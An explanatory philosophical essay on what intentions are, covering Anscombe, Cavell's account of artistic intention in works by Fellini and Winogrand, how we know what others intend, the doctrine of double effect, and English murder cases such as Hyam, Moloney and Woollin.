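This position can account for the man who never builds his squirrel house, because his intention is like a recipe he never uses. It is also compatible with much of what Anscombe said. A creature that never did anything on purpose could not have intentions, just as people who never cooked could not have recipes. We explain what an intention is by starting from intentional action, even though a particular intention often exists before the action.

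George Wilson and Carl Ginet have objected that such accounts are circular. If what I intend is always to do something *intentionally*, then we can't use intentions to explain what it is to act intentionally. But the premise is doubtful, because I can do what I intended without doing it intentionally. For example, I might intend to skip breakfast and then skip it because I forget about it. Even if the premise were true, the circle might be harmless, because the account is meant to say what acting intentionally consists in, not to teach the idea to someone who lacks it.

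Those who take this position can also respond to the climber case in two ways. They can keep looking for a definition of "the right way", or they can say that carrying out an intention is a basic relation that we all recognise but cannot analyse further. If they choose the second, no deviant causal chain can refute them, because the climber did not carry out an intention to let go. But they then explain intentional action using a notion that only someone who already understood intentional action could apply.

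## How does Cavell find an artist's intention in the work?

Cavell argued, against Wimsatt and Beardsley, that a critic can find out what an artist intended by looking harder at the work. We can usually ask a woman why she opened a window, but a critic often has only the poem or film to go on, because the poet is dead or the director won't explain it. If an intention is a state in the artist's head, the critic seems to need evidence about that state.

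### A head, not a hat

In "The Intentional Fallacy", Wimsatt and Beardsley accept that poets have intentions and that a "designing intellect" causes a poem. But they think a critic cannot learn from this cause how good the poem is or what it means. They compare judging a poem to judging a pudding or a machine. People can tell whether a pudding is good without hearing what the cook had in mind.

Wimsatt and Beardsley's best-known argument is a dilemma. If the poet succeeded in doing what he was trying to do, the poem shows what that was, and nobody needs to ask him. If he failed, a critic has to look for his intention outside the poem, in the poet's letters or his friends' memories, and will learn about something that never got into the poem. Wimsatt and Beardsley relied on the rules of the language, which are available to every reader, for the meaning of the words.

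This argument depends on their view that the intention comes before the poem and is over by the time anyone reads it. Mathew Abbott, in *Recognizing Human Action*, quotes their statement that a mass of "sensory and mental experience" lies behind every poem and in some sense causes it, but that readers need not know about it. On this view, a question about the intention is not a question about the poem. The first half of the dilemma still leaves room for intention. If a successful poem shows what the poet was trying to do, then a reader can at least sometimes find the intention by reading the poem, which is very nearly what Cavell believed.

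At Oberlin in 1965, Beardsley applied the same idea to music and painting. He said the worth of a piece of music lies in "patterns of inner relationship" among its sounds. He also said that if you were enjoying an abstract painting and then learned that a child, a chimpanzee or a machine had made it, the discovery would not invalidate your response.

Cavell replied that anyone can find patterns of that sort in hand claps, tapping feet or tinkling spoons. According to Barrowman, Cavell thought such sounds may be musical but are not music, because they have no point. Hand claps can be music when somebody has composed them, as in Steve Reich's *Clapping Music* (1972). For Cavell, the first fact about works of art is that somebody means them, and means other people to understand them.

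Michaels defends Cavell with a variation on Beardsley's example of the painting. Suppose you admire the way the painting makes the artist's process part of its form, while your friend admires the way it rejects form altogether. If you learn that a chimpanzee painted it, the two of you have nothing left to argue about. You may still enjoy the colours, but only as you enjoy a sunset. Beardsley was right that some of our pleasure would survive the discovery, but if he thought our interpretation would survive too, he was mistaken.

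### Asking Fellini

Cavell's main example is Federico Fellini's film *La Strada* (1954), in which a travelling strongman buys a simple young woman from her mother and takes her on the road. Cavell saw it as a version of the story of Philomel. In Ovid's telling, King Tereus rapes Philomel, his wife's sister, and cuts out her tongue. She weaves a cloth that shows what he did, and later becomes a bird, in most versions a nightingale. In the film, the young woman, played by Giulietta Masina, hardly speaks, and the strongman forces himself on her. She tells of it by repeatedly playing one tune on a trumpet. As Cavell describes the ending, the tune fills a deserted beach and finally reaches her "barbarous king".

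A critic could ask Fellini whether he intended his film's connection with Philomel. Wimsatt and Beardsley had already considered a similar case, in which someone writes to T. S. Eliot to ask whether a line about mermaids alludes to John Donne. They said that Eliot's answer would settle nothing about the poem, because critics do not settle questions by consulting an oracle. Cavell partly agreed. If Fellini denied the connection, Cavell would not take the director's word over his own conviction. He would ask less to get confirmation than to find out whether Fellini had recognised this fact about his film.

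Cavell then imagines an opponent who objects that if Fellini's word does not decide the matter, what counts is what he did, and what he intended is irrelevant. Cavell answers that we investigate a person's intentions precisely to find out what he has done and what he is responsible for.

Saying what Fellini did, like saying what the man at the pump did, requires choosing among descriptions. "A girl plays the trumpet" and "A silenced woman tells what happened to her" describe the same scenes in *La Strada*. So the opponent cannot treat what Fellini did as a plain fact about the film and then set his intention aside. But the opponent can reply that a man who doesn't know about the poison still poisons the household, and that *La Strada* might likewise retell the story of Philomel whether Fellini meant it to or not. Asking about his intentions tells us what he did on purpose, which is only part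 of what he did.

Cavell then imagines pressing Fellini about the parallel. Fellini might say that this was just how he felt about his character, and that it is odd the story never occurred to him. Or he might say that he had tried several times to put the story into a modern setting, without success, and had now done it without realising. In such cases Cavell is inclined to say that Fellini intended the connection. He doesn't want to call the intention unconscious, because he thinks people use that word when they assume that intentions have to be conscious. He adds that saying artists intend their works doesn't imply that they intend each bit separately.

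Barrowman tries this out on two films whose makers recorded commentaries. In Michael Mann's *Collateral* (2004), a hired killer breaks off a job to save the taxi driver he has forced to drive him around, then gives him an irritated look. Mann explains that the killer is irritated because the driver has inconsiderately put himself in danger. Barrowman had always thought the killer was annoyed at having shown that he cared about the driver, and keeps this reading, which much else in the film supports, as a deeper layer of the scene.

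In *Steve Jobs* (2015), directed by Danny Boyle, Jobs stands alone in a lift with his eyes closed. Barrowman thought Jobs was resting until the screenwriter, Aaron Sorkin, said in his commentary that Jobs's mind is loudest when he is alone and it is quiet. This time Barrowman gave up the old reading, and then saw more clearly how the scene prepares for a later one, in which Jobs shuts his eyes again and cannot keep out the thought of his daughter.

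Barrowman judges a reading by how much of the rest of the film it helps to explain, both when overruling Mann and when giving way to Sorkin. This fits Cavell's view that a question about intention should take us further into the work. If an intention were a private fact that only its owner could report, it would be arbitrary to overrule one and give way to the other. Beardsley could object that, on this approach, Sorkin's remark was only a useful hint that any sharp-eyed viewer might have given. That is true, but the hint was about what the silence was *for*, and nobody would ask that if a faulty projector had caused it.

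### Headlights and responsibility

In "Being Odd, Getting Even" (1986), Cavell recalls that Austin compared intending to headlights in a 1955 seminar at Harvard. Cavell suggests Austin may have been thinking that nobody drives anywhere by hanging headlights from his shoulders, sitting in an armchair with a loose steering wheel and imagining a destination. An intention is useful only as part of actually getting somewhere. The comparison also suits artists who work out what they are making as they go, since headlights light up the next stretch of road and not the whole route. But the comparison is limited, because headlights are a separate part of a car, just as a starter motor is.

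Cavell uses the comparison against two extremes. Humpty Dumpty tells Alice that a word means just what he chooses it to mean, so for him intention is everything. The comedian W. C. Fields, whom Cavell pictures in the armchair with headlights that light his way to nowhere, is the other extreme. Cavell asks whether Fields is our only alternative to Humpty Dumpty. If some theorists exaggerate the importance of intention, that is no reason for others to say it counts for nothing.

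Responsibility is as important to Cavell as intention. In *The World Viewed* (1971), he writes of the artist's "absolute responsibility" for what he does and asserts in his work. Any cut or camera movement in a film may or may not mean something. To say anything of interest about a stairway on the screen, a critic has to explain why the director shows it here, in this way and in connection with this character. Cavell calls "Why is this as it is?" the critical question, and it closely resembles Anscombe's "Why?".

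This notion of responsibility is especially helpful for films, because so many people make them. Barrowman mentions that Leonardo DiCaprio, who plays an ageing actor in Quentin Tarantino's *Once Upon a Time in Hollywood* (2019), thought of having his character forget his lines. Tarantino could have said no, but he kept the idea and so made it part of his film. We can therefore reasonably ask him why it is there.

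Cavell thought that audiences have responsibilities too. Critics often say that the speaker of Matthew Arnold's "Dover Beach" is a mask rather than Arnold himself, and that we only overhear him. Cavell grants that this explains something, but he thinks it leaves out Arnold's responsibility for speaking when he knows that people will overhear, and ours for listening, since we have to accept his words or refuse them. Barrowman goes further and suspects that people who deny that intention is relevant want to escape this responsibility. Perhaps some do, but even if Wimsatt and Beardsley had that motive, they could still have been right.

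Tying intention so closely to responsibility creates a difficulty, because people can be responsible for things they did not intend. A careless driver is responsible for the accident he causes, and a director may have to answer for a joke that turns out to be cruel, even if he never considered that it might be. So even if Fellini is answerable for the resemblance between his film and the story of Philomel, it does not follow that he intended it.

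### Would Anscombe accept Fellini's answer?

By Anscombe's test, the man who doesn't know that the plank is Smith's is not intentionally sawing Smith's plank. Fellini says that he retold the story of Philomel without realising it, so he seems to be in the same position, yet Cavell says that he intended to retell it.

In *The World and the Will*, Schwenkler cites Cavell's essay as developing a position similar to Anscombe's. Anscombe and Cavell agree that we should look for intentions in what people do and make, but they seem to disagree about what the agent has to know.

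Part of the disagreement is only apparent. Anscombe did not require people to think about what they are doing to do it intentionally, as her example of the torn-up message shows. Rob Chodat, in *Doing Art and Doing Other Things*, points to her remark that someone with a skill completely understands what she is doing but does not consider the details of her movements at all. The literary critic E. D. Hirsch, whom Barrowman quotes, similarly thought it no more remarkable for an author not to be conscious of everything he means than not to be conscious of everything he does. So Anscombe can accept that Fellini did not intend each bit of his film separately. But "retelling Philomel's story" describes the film as a whole rather than a detail like the angle of the trumpet, and Fellini did not have it in mind even in the background.

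Of the two replies that Cavell imagines for Fellini, the first is easier to reconcile with Anscombe. Fellini knew that he was making a film about a woman who can barely speak and who tells her trouble in music, and he could have said why he gave her a trumpet. When Cavell mentions Philomel, Fellini recognises what he was doing all along. He is less like the man with Smith's plank, who has to learn who owns it, than like a cook who learns that the French name for her onion sauce is *soubise*. But a version of a story has to draw on that story, and if Fellini didn't notice that he was drawing on Philomel's, then strictly speaking he didn't intend to draw on it.

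In the second reply, Fellini says that he had tried to film the story before and now did so without realising. Anscombe has good reason not to accept this as showing that the retelling was intentional. Fellini did what he had once meant to do, but so does a man who plans to skip breakfast and then skips it only because he forgets to eat, and he doesn't skip it intentionally. Cavell could answer that the old project, unlike the plan to skip breakfast, was still guiding Fellini's choices. It may have been, but then the retelling is intentional because an aim persisted in Fellini and shaped the film while he was unaware of it. This sounds much more like the inner-state view than like anything in Anscombe or Cavell.

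The two can therefore agree that an artist intended something if, on hearing it described, he would recognise it as what he was doing, without having to learn any new facts about what he did. This principle covers Fellini's first reply, apart from the debt to Ovid, and excludes the second. Applying it takes judgment, because a director may agree to almost anything an admiring critic suggests.

### The man with the moustache

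A street photographer has much less control than Fellini, who could tell Masina where to stand. In 1938 Henri Cartier-Bresson photographed Cardinal Pacelli, the future Pope Pius XII, in a crowd in Paris. Towards the upper left, a man with a moustache is looking down and away from the cardinal. The philosopher Dominic McIver Lopes says that Cartier-Bresson showed the man looking away, but not intentionally under that description. According to Lopes, every action, not just taking a photograph, is unintentional under some description. For example, a guard who switches on a light also draws 5.4 amps, though she does not mean to.

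In *Anscombe and Winogrand, Danto and Mapplethorpe* (2016), Michaels agrees with Lopes that photographers need no special theory of action, but thinks this doesn't explain the interesting difference between photography and painting. If the picture were a painting, we might disagree about what the artist meant by having the man look down, but we could hardly doubt that the artist meant him to look down. With a photograph, we can ask whether the artist meant anything at all by the man's looking down.

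Schwenkler sharpens the difference between painting and photography. In Gustave Courbet's painting *The Grain Sifters*, a boy peers into a machine. If we discovered that Courbet had not meant to paint a boy, we would have to say that there was no boy in the painting, only a splotch that looked like one. The man with the moustache, however, would still be in Cartier-Bresson's photograph even if we discovered that Cartier-Bresson had never noticed him.

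Some photographers get rid of the problem. Thomas Demand built a lawn in his studio, blade by blade, and photographed it. Michaels is more interested in Garry Winogrand, who worked in the street and photographed what he found there. Winogrand said, "I photograph to find out what something will look like photographed." He took pictures very fast, sometimes dozens at a time, and put the film away for a year or two, until he barely remembered taking the pictures. Then he made contact sheets and chose which pictures to print.

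Winogrand's case seems to be the reverse of what Anscombe describes. Her example is a person who knows what she is writing even with her eyes shut. Winogrand looked through the viewfinder, yet said he could not know whether he had a good picture until he saw it. If he had to find out by observation what he had done, it is hard to see how he did it intentionally.

Michaels answers in *I Do What Happens* that pressing the button was only one part of what Winogrand was doing. Shooting, waiting, choosing and printing all belong to making a picture, and at each stage he could have answered the question "Why?". This is a good answer, and it fits what Thompson and Lavin say about actions with phases. Winogrand knew all along that he was making photographs, but not how they would turn out. A potter who opens the kiln to see how the glaze came out is in much the same position.

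Michaels also tries to show that Winogrand's intention is visible in the result. *Los Angeles, 1964* shows a woman outside her house, seen through the window of a car. The critic and philosopher Arthur Danto regarded Winogrand's pictures of women as little more than records of their clothes and of his own desire. Michaels points out that the car window is at an angle to the edges of the print. The window frames a view of the woman that any voyeur might enjoy. But the print also includes part of the car and bits of the garden, and the contrast between the window frame and the edges of the print makes these part of the picture, though they are not part of the view. Michaels concludes that Winogrand was making a picture and not just looking at someone.

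He contrasts this with Andy Warhol's *Brillo Boxes* (1964), which on Danto's account look just like the cartons in a supermarket. Danto inferred that a work of art must be an object plus something we cannot see in it, just as he thought an action is a bodily movement plus something else. This is again the bad picture that Cavell criticizes, but Danto, unlike Wimsatt and Beardsley, concluded that the invisible addition is essential.

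Michaels's account of the two frames is persuasive. Winogrand may have noticed them only on the contact sheet, but the account still holds if choosing the picture was part of making it. The harder case is the film he had never looked at when he died in 1984, which held at least 300,000 pictures. Michaels suggests that by the end Winogrand's picture-making consisted only of pressing the button. One could say that he was still making pictures, just as McDowell's woman was crossing the street when the bus hit her. But she was on her way to the other side, and it is doubtful whether Winogrand was still working towards developing and printing his film.

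### The replies to Michaels

The online journal *nonsite* published five replies to Michaels's essays on Anscombe and art, and he answered them in *Eyes Wide Shut*.

Joshua Landy, in *Art, Intention, and Everyday Psychology*, agrees that we cannot do without intention. In 2004 a cleaner at Tate Britain threw away a bag of rubbish that was part of a work by Gustav Metzger, and only the artist's intention distinguished it from other rubbish. Landy also describes an experiment in which Susan Gelman and Paul Bloom showed children a crude cardboard box. Five-year-olds were much more likely to call it a box if they heard that someone had carefully cut, folded and glued it than if they heard that a cat had scratched it into that shape.

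But Landy thinks Davidson's causal theory explains all this perfectly well, as long as critics consider the intention the artist has when he decides the work is finished and shows it to people, not the one he had when he began. Cartier-Bresson did not make anyone look down, but he chose to show us this picture. Landy adds that the intention belongs to a "postulated artist", an idea he takes from Nehamas. This is the person we imagine as having meant all the work's effects, and we need him because we often know little about the real artist.

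Michaels objects to the postulated artist. When Andrew Marvell wrote of "vegetable love" in the seventeenth century, he meant a love that grows, but a modern reader may think of cabbages. Nehamas rules out the modern reading by requiring that the postulated author could have existed at the time. Michaels asks why we should care what Marvell might have meant if we do not care what he did mean. The objection is strong, but Landy can drop the postulated artist and keep the rest of his view by talking about the real Cartier-Bresson's decision to show the picture. He then has a simple account of photography that treats intention as an inner state. It also implies, sensibly, that Winogrand's unseen pictures are not yet works, because he never chose to show them. But it does not cover Cavell's example of Fellini, who hears about Philomel only after his film has come out.

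Michaels takes Anscombe to hold that someone who writes with her eyes shut does the essential thing even if the pen has run dry. Schwenkler thinks this is a misreading and that Anscombe was stating an objection rather than her own view, which is also how Özaltun reads her remark about the blackboard. Michaels replies that unless we count the writer's own knowledge of what she is doing, we cannot even say that she is *failing* to write "I am a fool". Michaels is right about this, but a person who is failing to write something is not writing it, so Schwenkler's point still holds.

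They agree in opposing Davidson, who wrote in his essay "Agency" that we never do more than move our bodies and that "the rest is up to nature". The artist Robert Morris copied this sentence onto one of a series of drawings he made blindfolded. On another he wrote that his hands were attempting to blacken the entire page. The lower part of that sheet is paler, and Michaels observes that without the note nobody could tell that Morris had been trying to cover it. A critic might have written at length about the contrast between dark and light. The example is a problem for the view that looking harder will always reveal the intention, although Morris did write his note on the drawing itself.

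Chodat doubts that Anscombe's examples help critics much. We can see at once what a carpenter is doing, but works of art puzzle us, and those with an obvious intention are often second-rate. Artists, unlike carpenters, also no longer agree on what counts as good work. Chodat quotes Cavell's own statement that a work of art "does not express some particular intention (as statements do)", but celebrates the fact that people can intend their lives at all.

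Michaels replies that Anscombe was never supposed to supply a method. She explains what we are doing when we ask why Walker Evans photographed a farm kitchen in Alabama as he did. The French philosopher Jacques Rancière lists several things that Evans might have been trying to do and concludes that we cannot tell from the photograph which it was. Michaels thinks that anyone who asks the question is already committed to one answer being true and the others false. He is right that there can be a true answer that we don't know. But that answer may be rather indefinite, since Evans may have wanted to leave the matter open, so Chodat is right to be suspicious when Michaels speaks of *the* meaning of a work.

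Magdalena Ostas, in *Form and Feeling in Photography*, complains that Michaels leaves out the people who look at art. Michaels admires artists who refuse to appeal to the viewer's feelings, and treats those feelings as irrelevant to what a work means. Ostas replies that questions about art are always questions about us. The paintings that the art historian Michael Fried admires seem to have been made without regard for the viewer, but the painters worked this way to absorb her, which they could not do if she didn't care.

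Michaels concedes that form and feeling need not conflict, and says that only certain artists have set one against the other. He still insists that no viewer's response can change what a work means. The disagreement is smaller than it seems. If an artist intends to make people laugh, a viewer who laughs has understood something. But if she laughs at a picture that the artist meant as a lament, her laughter does not make it a joke.

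Abbott sides with Cavell against Beardsley but defends the chimpanzee, whose work Michaels had described as paint "randomly applied" to a canvas. A chimpanzee who takes care to hit the canvas may well know what he is doing, and may even mean something by it. Abbott says the chimpanzee lacks a place in the practice of painting, with a history that he could continue or reject. Michaels answers that his argument doesn't depend on what chimpanzees can do, because Beardsley thought it made no difference whether the chimpanzee meant anything. He also cites experiments by Daniel Povinelli, who concluded that chimpanzees look where others are looking without understanding that the others see, though later experimenters have disputed this. Abbott's account is closer to Anscombe's, because it distinguishes the chimpanzee from an artist by the circumstances in which they apply the paint, not by the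 concepts they have.

Abbott also has a political objection. Michaels writes about capitalism mainly as a cause of inequality, and Abbott thinks he overlooks that employers buy people's capacity for intentional action and so deny them what Marx called "free activity". Michaels doubts that an action becomes less intentional when it becomes less free. He is right by Anscombe's test, because someone who hands over her wallet at gunpoint can say why she is doing it.

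## How can we tell what others intend if we cannot look inside them?

A bystander who sees a woman hand over her wallet at gunpoint can say what she is doing and why. On the inner-state view, he sees her arm move and infers the state of mind behind the movement. On the constitutive view, he sees her giving the robber her wallet, and when he describes her action that way, he is already stating one of her intentions.

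Judges usually talk as if a bystander must infer what someone intends. Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, cites judicial remarks that intention is a state of mind, that nobody can look into an accused person's mind, and that courts have no meter or X-ray machine to show its contents. Jurors therefore have to infer the intention from what the accused did and said and from the circumstances. A judge can think this without believing in an immaterial soul, since someone who identifies the mind with the brain may also hold that conduct is only evidence of what goes on inside, because we lack a suitable instrument.

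### Inferring an intention and seeing one

Duff's first objection is that if we only ever observe other people's bodies, we cannot infer their intentions as a doctor infers measles from a rash. The doctor can make her inference because other doctors have found the virus in people with such rashes, and she could test for it now. On this view, nobody has ever observed other people's intentions alongside their movements, so I can check the connection only in myself. Duff compares generalising from my own case to distrusting every red-haired man because one of them keeps attacking me. Asking people what they intend would not help, since I would first have to infer that the sounds they make are speech.

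This refutes the idea that we know other minds by analogy with our own. But people can infer that something exists without ever having seen it. Chemists believed in atoms long before anyone had produced an image of one, because atoms explained how substances combine. Bratman can likewise say that we attribute plans to people because plans explain why they book hotels and turn down invitations.

Duff also asks what evidence the inference starts from. In his example, he sees Ian punch Pat in a pub. If he had inferred the punch from bare movements, he should be able to describe those movements without mentioning punching and explain how they led him to his conclusion. Few people could do this. When Ian buys a ticket to London, we can easily tell that he intends to go there, but we would learn almost nothing from a description of moving fingers and a piece of card. An opponent can reply that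 a nurse calls a mark a burn without conscious reasoning, although the word implies that heat caused it. Duff answers that we should then be able to describe the evidence by itself. This answer is too hasty, because most of us recognise a friend's face without being able to list the features we rely on.

Anscombe remarks in section 4 of *Intention* that an onlooker can usually tell what someone is doing and means to do, and everyday cases support this. In *What Have I Done?*, Chappell (2013) describes a man crossing the street to a bar, licking his lips and feeling for his wallet as he pushes at the door. Anyone can see that he means to get a beer, just as anyone can see the time by looking at a clock. He might be an actor or a detective, but the fact that we can be misled in some cases doesn't show that we never see what people intend.

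The clock also shows that the observation proves little about what intentions are. A clock face is not the time, and Chappell accepts that the man's behaviour is not his intention. Duff makes the stronger claim that Ian's intention to hit Pat is identical with his hitting her. Seeing the punch cannot establish this because, as Speaks argued when he compared intentions with electrons, how we find out about a thing may tell us little about its nature.

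Duff has a better argument for connecting intentions with conduct. If they were quite distinct, we could imagine a world in which people had plenty of intentions but nobody ever did what they intended. He thinks we cannot imagine this, because a state with no tendency to lead to the action would be an idle thought, not an intention. He seems to be right, but someone who thinks of an intention as something like a recipe can agree, since she also says that we must mention the action to explain what the intention is. The argument defeats only the view that we could identify intentions first and discover afterwards that they tend to produce actions.

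### Lies, secret plans and mixed aims

In section 4, Anscombe also explains why people suppose that a man is the sole authority on his own intentions. One reason is that he may form an intention and then change his mind before acting on it. In a passage Holton quotes, she grants that such an intention can be complete even though it remains "a purely interior thing".

Even when someone has started to act, an observer may be unsure what she is up to. In Duff's pub example, Jane is walking towards the fight, but she could be going to stop it or to join in. Duff may even be wrong about the punch, if Ian was demonstrating a boxer's left hook and misjudged the distance. We do have to infer in these cases, but Duff thinks we infer the larger pattern an action belongs to rather than a hidden state. We would understand Jane better if we knew how she gets on with Ian, what she would count as success,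 and what she would do if the fight ended before she got there. He compares the task to working out the argument of a book with some pages missing.

Someone who holds the inner-state view will ask what makes it true *now* that Jane would turn round if the fight ended, and the obvious answer is something about her present state of mind. Duff can reply that we can identify this state only by describing what she is doing and would do. Both seem right, and the disagreement makes no difference to how we should find out what Jane intends.

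Sometimes the same movements fit different aims. In Chappell's example, John runs at Emma from one side to pull her out of the way of George, a rapist who is running at her from the other. Emma sees only John, takes him for an attacker and shoots him dead, while George escapes. Perhaps nobody will ever know why John ran. We could ask what each man had done in the past, as courts often do, but that might not be enough. It would still be a fact that John was trying to rescue Emma, even if only he was in a position to say so.

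An action can also have several aims at once. Chappell went for a bike ride to get some air, test a new bike, exercise and see a fine church hall. Anyone who asks for *the* intention of the ride assumes there was only one. So finding an innocent aim does not rule out a guilty one.

Lies are less of a problem for Anscombe than one might expect. Suppose I walk down a certain street so that you will think I am going to the museum. Richter (2020) points out in *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It* that my walk embodies a real intention to deceive you. The walk can't be false to my intention in the way my words can. You have misdescribed what I am doing, and you could correct the mistake by learning more about what I do next.

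Intentions are harder to identify when people keep them secret and have not yet acted on them. Duff compares such an intention to a promise, because it commits the person to a future action. The comparison is imperfect because, as Davidson noted, a person who changes her mind owes herself no apology. Suppose a man plans a murder, tells nobody, buys nothing and dies in his sleep. Nothing he did shows what he intended. Duff can say only that the intention would have shown if he had lived, whereas on the inner-state view the intention was already in his mind. English criminal courts avoid this difficulty because, as Duff explains, the law does not punish an intention until the person begins to carry it out.

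Duff thinks the secret planner, who alone knows what he intends, knows it as the person who has made up his mind, not by observing something in his own mind. This view is in the spirit of Anscombe's account of practical knowledge, and it allows that other people sometimes know better. Chappell, for example, describes a man who has said every evening for twenty-five years that he will just put his head round the door of the bar and ask whether Jeff has been in, and who has always stayed until closing time.

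### The little speech and double effect

The man in the bar doorway may be sincere, and so may Anscombe's man at the pump, who says he doesn't care about the poison and is only doing his job. In section 25 she considers whether he could make this true by saying it to himself while he pumps. She calls it "obvious bosh" that a person can determine his intentions by talking to himself in this way.

If people could decide what they intend by telling themselves a story about it, they could choose what to answer for, which Millgram calls socially unworkable. He cites Anscombe's later examples of people who tell themselves that a bribe to a politician is only a mark of friendship, or that simony, the sale of spiritual things, is a way of training local people to support the Church. What they are doing depends on what they hand over and what they expect in return.

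Few philosophers who treat intentions as mental states would say that a man can choose his intention by making a little speech to himself. For Bratman, an intention is a plan that guides conduct, so a sentence in the head that guides nothing is not an intention. If the man at the pump has been hired to deliver poisoned water, he will keep pumping until it arrives, whatever he tells himself. Anscombe's argument therefore defeats only the view that we can produce an intention at will by thinking certain words.

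That view has nevertheless had defenders who put it to practical use. In the *Provincial Letters* (1656–57), Blaise Pascal mocked Jesuit moralists who taught people to "direct" their intentions. Duelling was a sin, but according to one authority Pascal cites, a gentleman who was challenged could go to the appointed place intending only to take a walk, wait for someone, and defend himself if attacked.

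The moralists were abusing a more respectable idea, which philosophers now call the doctrine of double effect. Thomas Aquinas held that someone who uses no more force than necessary against an attacker may intend only to save his own life, even if the attacker dies. The standard modern version permits an action with a foreseen bad effect on four conditions:

1. The action is good in itself, or at least not wrong.
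2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify allowing the bad one.

Chappell thinks the doctrine of double effect has a proper use. Thomas More knew that resisting Henry VIII would probably leave his wife a widow, but he did not intend that, and it was Henry who had him executed. Without some distinction between what people aim at and what they foresee, More would be as responsible for his execution as Henry was.

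The abuse is to pick a harmless description of what one is doing and treat it as one's whole intention. Chappell quotes a later paper in which Anscombe compares this to saying "I am merely moving a knife through such-and-such a region of space" when a human neck is there. An action is intentional only under some descriptions, but Anscombe denies that the agent can choose them by an inner act of attention. The descriptions the agent has to accept depend on the circumstances and the means the agent has chosen.

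If people could choose what they intend, the second and third conditions of the doctrine of double effect would exclude almost nothing. Chappell mentions a bomber who says he intends to end the war by pressing a button, not by destroying a city, which is close to what some of Truman's defenders said. Only the fourth condition would still restrict what people may do, and it merely weighs good effects against bad. Yet most people who rely on the doctrine believe that some actions are wrong however good their effects.

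Not every narrow description of an intention comes from an inner speech, though. To save the mother, a surgeon performing a craniotomy crushes the skull of a baby stuck in the birth canal. The Catholic philosopher Germain Grisez argued that the surgeon's plan need only be to change the dimensions of the baby's head. The surgeon may mean this sincerely, since the baby's death does nothing to help the mother, and the surgeon would be delighted if the baby survived. Showing that intentions are not inner speeches does not refute Grisez, and the view that intentions are plans seems to support him.

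Chappell answers that our shared understanding of what counts as doing a thing determines which descriptions of an action apply. Crushing a baby's head is killing the baby, and the surgeon knows it. Grisez also says that a woman who shoots a rapist in the head need not intend his death. Chappell replies that the woman obviously intends to kill him and is entirely justified. Chappell's account of the shooting is more believable, and it avoids a bad habit of defenders of double effect, who are tempted to deny that a killing was intentional whenever they think it permissible.

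Shared understanding helps less when people disagree about what someone has done, which is when they most need a doctrine. Those who locate intention in a person's plan can add that someone who chooses to crush a skull has chosen to inflict a fatal injury, because inflicting that injury is what crushing a skull is. She cannot leave the injury out of her plan by thinking only about the skull's measurements. This brings them close to Anscombe, who also thought that the means someone chooses limit what she can deny intending.

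### Mrs Hyam's fire

Criminal lawyers have to draw the same distinction between aiming at a result and foreseeing it. They call an intention direct when the agent aims at the result, either for its own sake or as a means to something else, and oblique when she does not aim at it but foresees it as a certain or almost certain effect of what she does. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had gone further and proposed that all the effects a person foresees as certain or probable should count as intended.

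Chappell's bike ride shows how this differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. Chappell knew that the ride would slightly alter the regional health statistics and that anyone who telephoned would get no answer, but didn't intend either effect. Chappell did intend to beat a personal best, although the wind made that unlikely. So a person can be certain that an action will have some result without intending it, and can intend a result that will probably not happen.

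In the early 1970s, Pearl Hyam poured petrol through Mrs Booth's letterbox and set it alight. She wanted to frighten Mrs Booth into leaving town and so separate her from a Mr Jones. Two of Mrs Booth's children died in the fire. Mrs Hyam admitted that she had foreseen death or serious injury as likely, but said she had not meant to kill anyone. The jury convicted her of murder, and in 1974 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the conviction.

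Duff shows that the judges disagreed about why. Lord Diplock saw no legal difference between wanting a result and knowing that it is likely, since in both cases the person is willing to produce it. Lord Hailsham insisted that foresight is not intention, because otherwise a surgeon who performs a desperate operation would intend to kill her patient. But he thought that people intend their ends, their means, and whatever is inseparable from these. In his example, a man who blows up an aircraft in flight to collect the insurance on its cargo intends the passengers' deaths, even though he has no use for them. Lord Hailsham added that Mrs Hyam intended to expose the family to danger, because the danger was her means of frightening Mrs Booth.

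On the inner-state view, the jurors had to infer what Mrs Hyam had in mind from her journey to the house, her precautions against discovery and her failure to call the fire brigade. The best explanation is that she planned to frighten Mrs Booth by setting fire to her house. The children's deaths were not part of the plan, since it would have worked just as well if everyone had got out.

Duff starts from what the jurors already knew, that Mrs Hyam set light to the petrol. This describes an intentional action. They could discover her further intentions by asking what she would have counted as success, what she would have done if Mrs Booth had moved away, and how she would have reacted if the house had not caught fire. From the answers they could tell that in setting light to the petrol she was setting fire to the house, and that in doing so she was trying to drive Mrs Booth away. She also killed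 two children, but she did none of this in order to kill them.

Both views therefore imply that she did not directly intend to kill, and they rely on much the same evidence. For Duff, a passing wish for the children's deaths as she struck the match would matter only if it affected what she did or would have done, for example by leading her to block the back door. Bratman could say that the wish would matter only if it affected her plan. Both would disagree with a juror who held a cruder inner-state view and thought that the wish alone would have been enough for her to intend the deaths.

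Duff also objects to treating the mental element of a crime as an event behind the act. Lawyers distinguish the *actus reus*, the outward part of an offence, from the *mens rea*, or guilty mind. A nephew who puts sugar in his aunt's tea commits attempted murder if he thinks it is poison and wants to kill her. Nobody could pick out the outward part of this crime without mentioning what he means to do, so the distinction cannot simply be one between movements and whatever happened in the mind before them.

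An intentional action doesn't need an earlier decision either. Duff picks up an old man's dropped shopping without deliberating or making up his mind. Some judges would say that he must have decided subconsciously. Duff replies that we would believe in such a decision only because we already knew that he had picked up the shopping on purpose, so we can't have inferred his intention from the decision. This is correct, but as Duff acknowledges, it leaves open whether subconscious decisions cause intentional actions.

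The courts kept trying to say how foresight relates to intention. In *Moloney* (1985), a man won a drunken contest with his stepfather to see who could load a shotgun faster, then pulled the trigger and killed him. He said it was a lark and he had not aimed. The trial judge had told the jury that a man intends whatever he foresees as probable. The House of Lords rejected this and allowed the appeal. Lord Bridge said that foresight is only evidence from which jurors may infer an intention. But he also said that a man who boards a plane he knows is going to Manchester "clearly intends" to go there, even if he hates the place and only wants to escape his pursuers. Duff points out that Lord Bridge did not make clear whether the man's certainty that he will arrive is evidence of his intention or amounts to it.

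In *Woollin* (1998), a father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The House of Lords held that if a defendant did not aim to kill or seriously injure, a jury may find that he intended to do so only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and he realised this. It replaced the father's murder conviction with one for manslaughter. By that standard Mrs Hyam, who thought death or injury likely but not certain, would have had a good defence. Lawyers still disagree about whether foresight of a virtual certainty is intention or merely allows jurors to find it.

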